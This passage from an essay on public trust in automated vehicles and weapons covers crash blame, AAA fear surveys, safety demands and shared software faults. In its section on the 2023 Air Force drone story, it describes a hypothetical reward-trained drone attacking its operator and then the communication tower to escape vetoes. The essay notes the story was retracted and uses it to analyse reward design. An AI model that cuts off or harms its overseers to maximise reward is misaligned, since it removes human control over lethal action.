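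Participants did not always blame machines less than people. In another version, the first driver was on a safe course and the second swerved into the pedestrian. Participants blamed the second driver more, by about 60 points in two studies, and whether that driver was a person or a machine made no reliable difference. Software that overrides a careful driver and kills someone would therefore take most of the blame. Awad and Levine think such crashes are the most likely to provoke an overreaction. This is a concern because automatic emergency braking, which has a good record of preventing crashes, also works by overriding the driver.

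### The person nearest the failure

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and that this protects the system and the company behind it.

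The aftermath of the Tempe crash fits part of Elish's argument. Uber's decisions contributed to the death, but prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, while the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment. But Vasquez was not watching the road, so she had more control over the outcome than Elish assumes. The Patriot crew that shot down the RAF Tornado are a better example of people who could easily have been blamed for others' decisions, because they followed their rules and had a minute to act on what their computer displayed.

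Blaming the supervisor is not necessarily a bias, because the driver of a Level 2 car has agreed to watch the road and does something wrong by breaking that promise. But if most people's attention fades when they supervise a reliable machine, punishing one driver leaves the next one just as likely to miss the hazard.

Awad and Levine worry that this will make juries too lenient with carmakers, and that court cases will therefore set safety standards that are too weak. As a precedent, they cite American carmakers before the 1960s, who had little liability for injuries to the people in their cars because the law blamed crashes on drivers. The carmakers had little reason to make interiors safer in a crash until legislation forced them to.

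The Florida verdict against Tesla is mixed evidence for their prediction. The jury gave the company only 33% of the responsibility, which is in line with the experiments, but it also ordered $200 million in punitive damages, which does not suggest leniency. Jurors also hear weeks of evidence about a company's decisions, whereas the participants in the experiments read a short account of one crash. The driver in Florida was pressing the accelerator, so he did more than fail to intervene.

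### Fear before and after the deaths of March 2018

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a federation of motoring clubs, has surveyed attitudes to self-driving cars since 2016. The table shows the share of people who said they would be afraid to ride in one.

| Survey | Afraid | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | |
| Late 2017 | 63% | −15 |
| April 2018 | 73% | +10 |
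| January 2019 | 71% | −2 |
| 2022 | 55% | Not comparable (new method) |
| 2023 | 68% | +13 |
| 2024 | 66% | −2 |
| January 2025 | 61% | −5 |

AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018) attributes the rise in April 2018 to high-profile incidents. The timing supports this, because the survey took place about a month after Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe. However, Walter Huang died in his Tesla five days after Herzberg, and Claims Journal's *Robot Ride Fears Escalate Following High-Profile Roadway Deaths* (2018) links the change to both crashes. The survey doesn't show how much each crash contributed, or whether respondents knew that Huang's car needed a driver's supervision.

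The rise in fear was probably real. AAA's *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) describes a telephone survey of 1,008 adults with a margin of error of 4 points. If the other surveys were of similar size, two of them would seldom differ by more than about six points by chance alone. Fear was still about as high in January 2019.

But fear fell more during 2017 than it rose after the deaths. It was highest in early 2017, before any self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. AAA's *More Americans Willing to Ride in Fully Self-Driving Cars* (2018) presents the drop as growing acceptance, which may be true, but few people had ridden in such a car by then, so experience of riding in one can't explain it. Nor was there a large body of driverless mileage to reassure them.

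AutoVision News' *AVs Fail To Gain Consumer Trust* notes that AAA changed its method and that comparable data start in 2021. The apparent fall in fear from 71% in 2019 to 55% in 2022 may therefore come partly from the new method. People may be more or less willing to admit fear to an interviewer than on a form.

Within the newer series, AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports the jump from 55% to 68%, which is larger than the one after Tempe. If AAA ran its 2023 survey in January, as it did in 2019 and 2025, the survey came months before a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. The next survey came after that crash, and Autoblog (2024) gives its figure as 66%, slightly lower than before. The worst injury to a pedestrian from a driverless taxi in those years thus had no visible effect on the national figure. AutoVision News quotes Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive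 engineering research, who said of the 2024 survey that people's apprehension was unsurprising after numerous well-publicised incidents with current vehicle technologies. Many small stories might well affect opinion more than one serious crash, but that explanation is so general that it could fit almost any rise.

The latest annual figure for drivers' fear of driverless cars, from January 2025, was 61%, according to F&I Magazine's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). Puma reports in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* that trust rose from 9% to 13%. The changes in fear and trust are both small, and it will take another year or two of data to tell whether they are a trend.

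In a report for AAA's research foundation, *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026) found that malfunction was drivers' most common concern at every level of automation. This is closer to a fear of unexpected behaviour than what most polls measure, though a driver who worries about malfunction may be thinking of a simple fault such as a dead battery.

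Over the same six years, people became more comfortable with fully automated trains and less comfortable with robotaxis. During that time, Waymo's cars had a far lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers. Drivers' preferences shifted towards Level 2 cars, although researchers have struggled to find a safety benefit from them. If people were following this evidence, their preferences should have shifted the other way. A simpler explanation is that most people have never seen the crash rates and would rather keep a steering wheel within reach.

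### How much safer a car must be

In Cox Automotive's autumn survey, 64% of Americans who had never ridden in a robotaxi said they would want it to be "significantly safer" than a human driver, according to Marketplace. The survey did not define the phrase with a number. If it meant half as many injury crashes, Waymo's cars would already qualify by both Waymo's own figures and independent ones from IIHS, but someone who took it to mean no serious crashes at all would never be satisfied.

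Part of the demand may come from how people rate their own driving. In a survey published in January 2018, AAA found that 73% of American drivers thought themselves better than average. Suppose a driver believes they crash half as often as the average person. A robotaxi that crashes 20% less often than average would then seem 60% more dangerous than driving themselves (0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6). The robotaxi would have to crash half as often as average to match their own supposed record, and they might want it to be even safer in return for giving up control.

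Some of these drivers, such as sober, attentive people in middle age, probably do crash less than average, and they should ask for a safer car than a drunk teenager needs. But a pedestrian is exposed to all the drivers in the city and benefits whenever a robotaxi replaces an average one.

People also set a higher standard when someone they love is at risk. In the 2019 survey, AAA found that 53% were comfortable with slow automated transport over short distances, such as airport people movers, and 44% with self-driving vehicles that deliver food or parcels. Only about one in five were comfortable with a self-driving car carrying their loved ones. This ranking seems sensible, because a parcel van has nobody inside to injure and a people mover is slow. It also means no single level of safety will make driverless vehicles acceptable for every use.

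### Whether error rates change minds about weapons

Polls show that most Americans want a person to make the final decision to kill, but they can't show whether people fear mistakes or object to killing by machine on principle. In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), published in the journal *Security Studies*, Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondřej Rosendorf used an experiment to try to separate these reasons. They tested how attitudes to "killer robots" respond to concerns about accidents, about who would be responsible for a bad outcome and about the indignity of death by machine.

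The risk of accidents had the most effect on people's views of autonomous weapons. According to the Peace Research Center Prague, people were averse to these weapons at first but quickly came to favour them over human-operated ones when told the autonomous weapon was less likely to misidentify its target. Mentioning a commander's responsibility or human dignity had only a limited effect.

This suggests that much public opposition depends on machines making more mistakes than people. It does not show that the moral objection has little support. Someone who already thinks it undignified to be killed by a machine will not change their answer when a researcher mentions dignity, because that tells them nothing new, whereas the error rate was new information. Even if few people shared the objection, that would not make it wrong.

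The choice of scenario may also have influenced earlier results. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a later study in several countries, points out that previous experiments relied almost entirely on American respondents and often described the targets as terrorists. Respondents may approve of almost any weapon against terrorists, but they might tolerate error less if the targets were conscripts or if the weapon were searching a town.

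Outside an experiment, the public does not know the error rates. Armed forces publish too little for anyone to compare autonomous drones with remotely piloted ones, and an enemy can change the rate by using decoys. If opinion shifts as readily as the *Security Studies* experiment suggests, a government could win support for a weapon by announcing a low error rate that outsiders cannot check. Publishing the test conditions along with the rate would make the claim much more credible.

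### The drone that attacked nobody

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society's summary of his talk, which Willison (2023) quoted on 1 June, described a simulated test of a drone sent to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. A human operator had the final say on each attack. Training had rewarded the drone for destroying the sites, so it treated the operator's refusals as an obstacle and attacked the operator. In PolitiFact's account, further training then taught the drone not to kill the operator, and it destroyed the communication tower instead.

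News sites reported the summary as fact. PC Gamer said that the attack had happened during a simulation, and the story spread widely on social media. On 2 June the society added a correction. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* explains that Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and that the test was a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he added. An Air Force spokesperson also denied running any such simulation. Some outlets then corrected their stories, including Jalopnik in *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*.

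The original version described a simulated drone attacking a simulated operator, so nobody was hurt. According to the correction, even the simulation never took place. That leaves only an argument about how to train software, which can be worked through with invented numbers.

Suppose a drone gets one point for each missile site it destroys, and the operator refuses permission for three sites out of ten. A drone that obeys scores seven. A drone that silences the operator and destroys every site scores ten, so training that maximises points favours silencing the operator. The designers might then subtract 20 points for killing the operator. A drone that kills the operator would now score −10, but one that destroys the tower that carries the refusals would still score ten.

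A better rule would give points only for sites the operator has approved. The drone would then score seven points by obeying and none after cutting itself off from approval. This would remove the reason for cutting itself off, though it would not prevent every kind of unwanted behaviour.

The argument shows that a badly designed reward could produce such behaviour in software capable of finding the tactic. It is not evidence that any drone has behaved this way, or of how likely one is to do so. Hamilton called the outcome plausible, and Stratton and Kehrt point out that his comments did not rule it out. However, someone who read only the first reports would remember the story as a test result, and might give it more weight than real accidents that sound less like a film.

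The accident in which the American drone boat capsized its towing boat and turned back towards the captain in the water somewhat resembles the story. But it apparently began with a mistaken command from the dock. Someone who thought the danger was a machine turning against its operator would not have thought of adding a button to block such commands.

### Twenty crashes and a hundred

Even an accurate story can distort judgment. Suppose human drivers cause 100 crashes in a year and driverless cars cause 20 over the same distance. Fifteen of the driverless cars' crashes are familiar, such as running into a car that stops suddenly. The other five result from mistakes no person would make, such as stopping on a motorway because a billboard shows a stop sign.

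Editors look for unusual stories. Suppose human drivers have about 100 familiar crashes, while machines have 15 familiar crashes and 5 strange ones. If 1% of familiar crashes and half of strange ones make the national news, the human drivers' crashes will produce about one story and the machines' crashes will produce 2.65 on average. The public will then see more than two and a half times as many stories about machines, although machines crash a fifth as often. About 94% of the stories about machines will concern the strange crashes, which make up a quarter of the machines' crashes.

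A reader who estimates danger from the number of memorable stories will mistake the safer kind of car for the more dangerous one, even if no journalist exaggerates. Journalists can correct this by reporting the number of crashes and the distance driven along with the strange case.

### What a shared fault adds

People still have good reason to give the five strange crashes extra weight, because cars with the same software share its faults.

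Suppose a fault causes a crash in a situation that arises once in every million miles. A person who would make the same mistake and drives 9,500 miles a year would encounter the situation about once in 105 years. Waymo's fleet, which adds about 50 million miles a quarter, would encounter it about every two days. Waymo took about six weeks to finish updating its cars after seven of them entered a construction site in May 2026. If it took as long to notice and correct this fault, its fleet would have about 23 crashes, and a fleet five times as large would have about 115. The first strange crash is therefore a sign that many more could follow, and a regulator is right to react to it more strongly than to a crash caused by a driver looking at a phone.

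In the example, each strange crash would have to count as much as 17 ordinary ones before the machines' total equalled the human drivers' (15 + 5 × 17 = 100). That is a lot, especially since the count already includes repeated crashes from the same fault. Giving those crashes extra weight because they share a fault would count the same harm twice.

The extra weight makes more sense for failures that have not happened yet. A fault that caused 100 crashes in a single day, once every 20 years on average, would add an average of five crashes a year. That is the same as the strange crashes in the example, yet 95% of yearly records would show none of them. A good record over a few years is therefore weak evidence about rare failures across a whole fleet. But to make the machines in the example as dangerous as human drivers, such a fault would have to cause about 1,600 crashes each time it struck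 (80 a year for 20 years). Caution about shared faults is a stronger reason to test new software on a few cars first, and to be able to stop the fleet quickly, than to prefer human drivers.

Human drivers share faults too. Millions drink and drive or read messages at the wheel, and no software update can correct that. A passenger choosing a ride home should mostly compare the overall risk, which is much lower in the example's driverless cars. A regulator deciding whether to let a company add thousands of cars should also ask what the strange crashes had in common and whether the company has removed the cause.

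Shared faults deserve more weight in weapons than in cars. The billboard in the example misleads cars only where someone happened to put it, but an enemy who finds an image that fools one drone will put it wherever it does the most harm. A low average error rate in tests gives little protection against this, because the enemy can choose conditions that make the drones fail.
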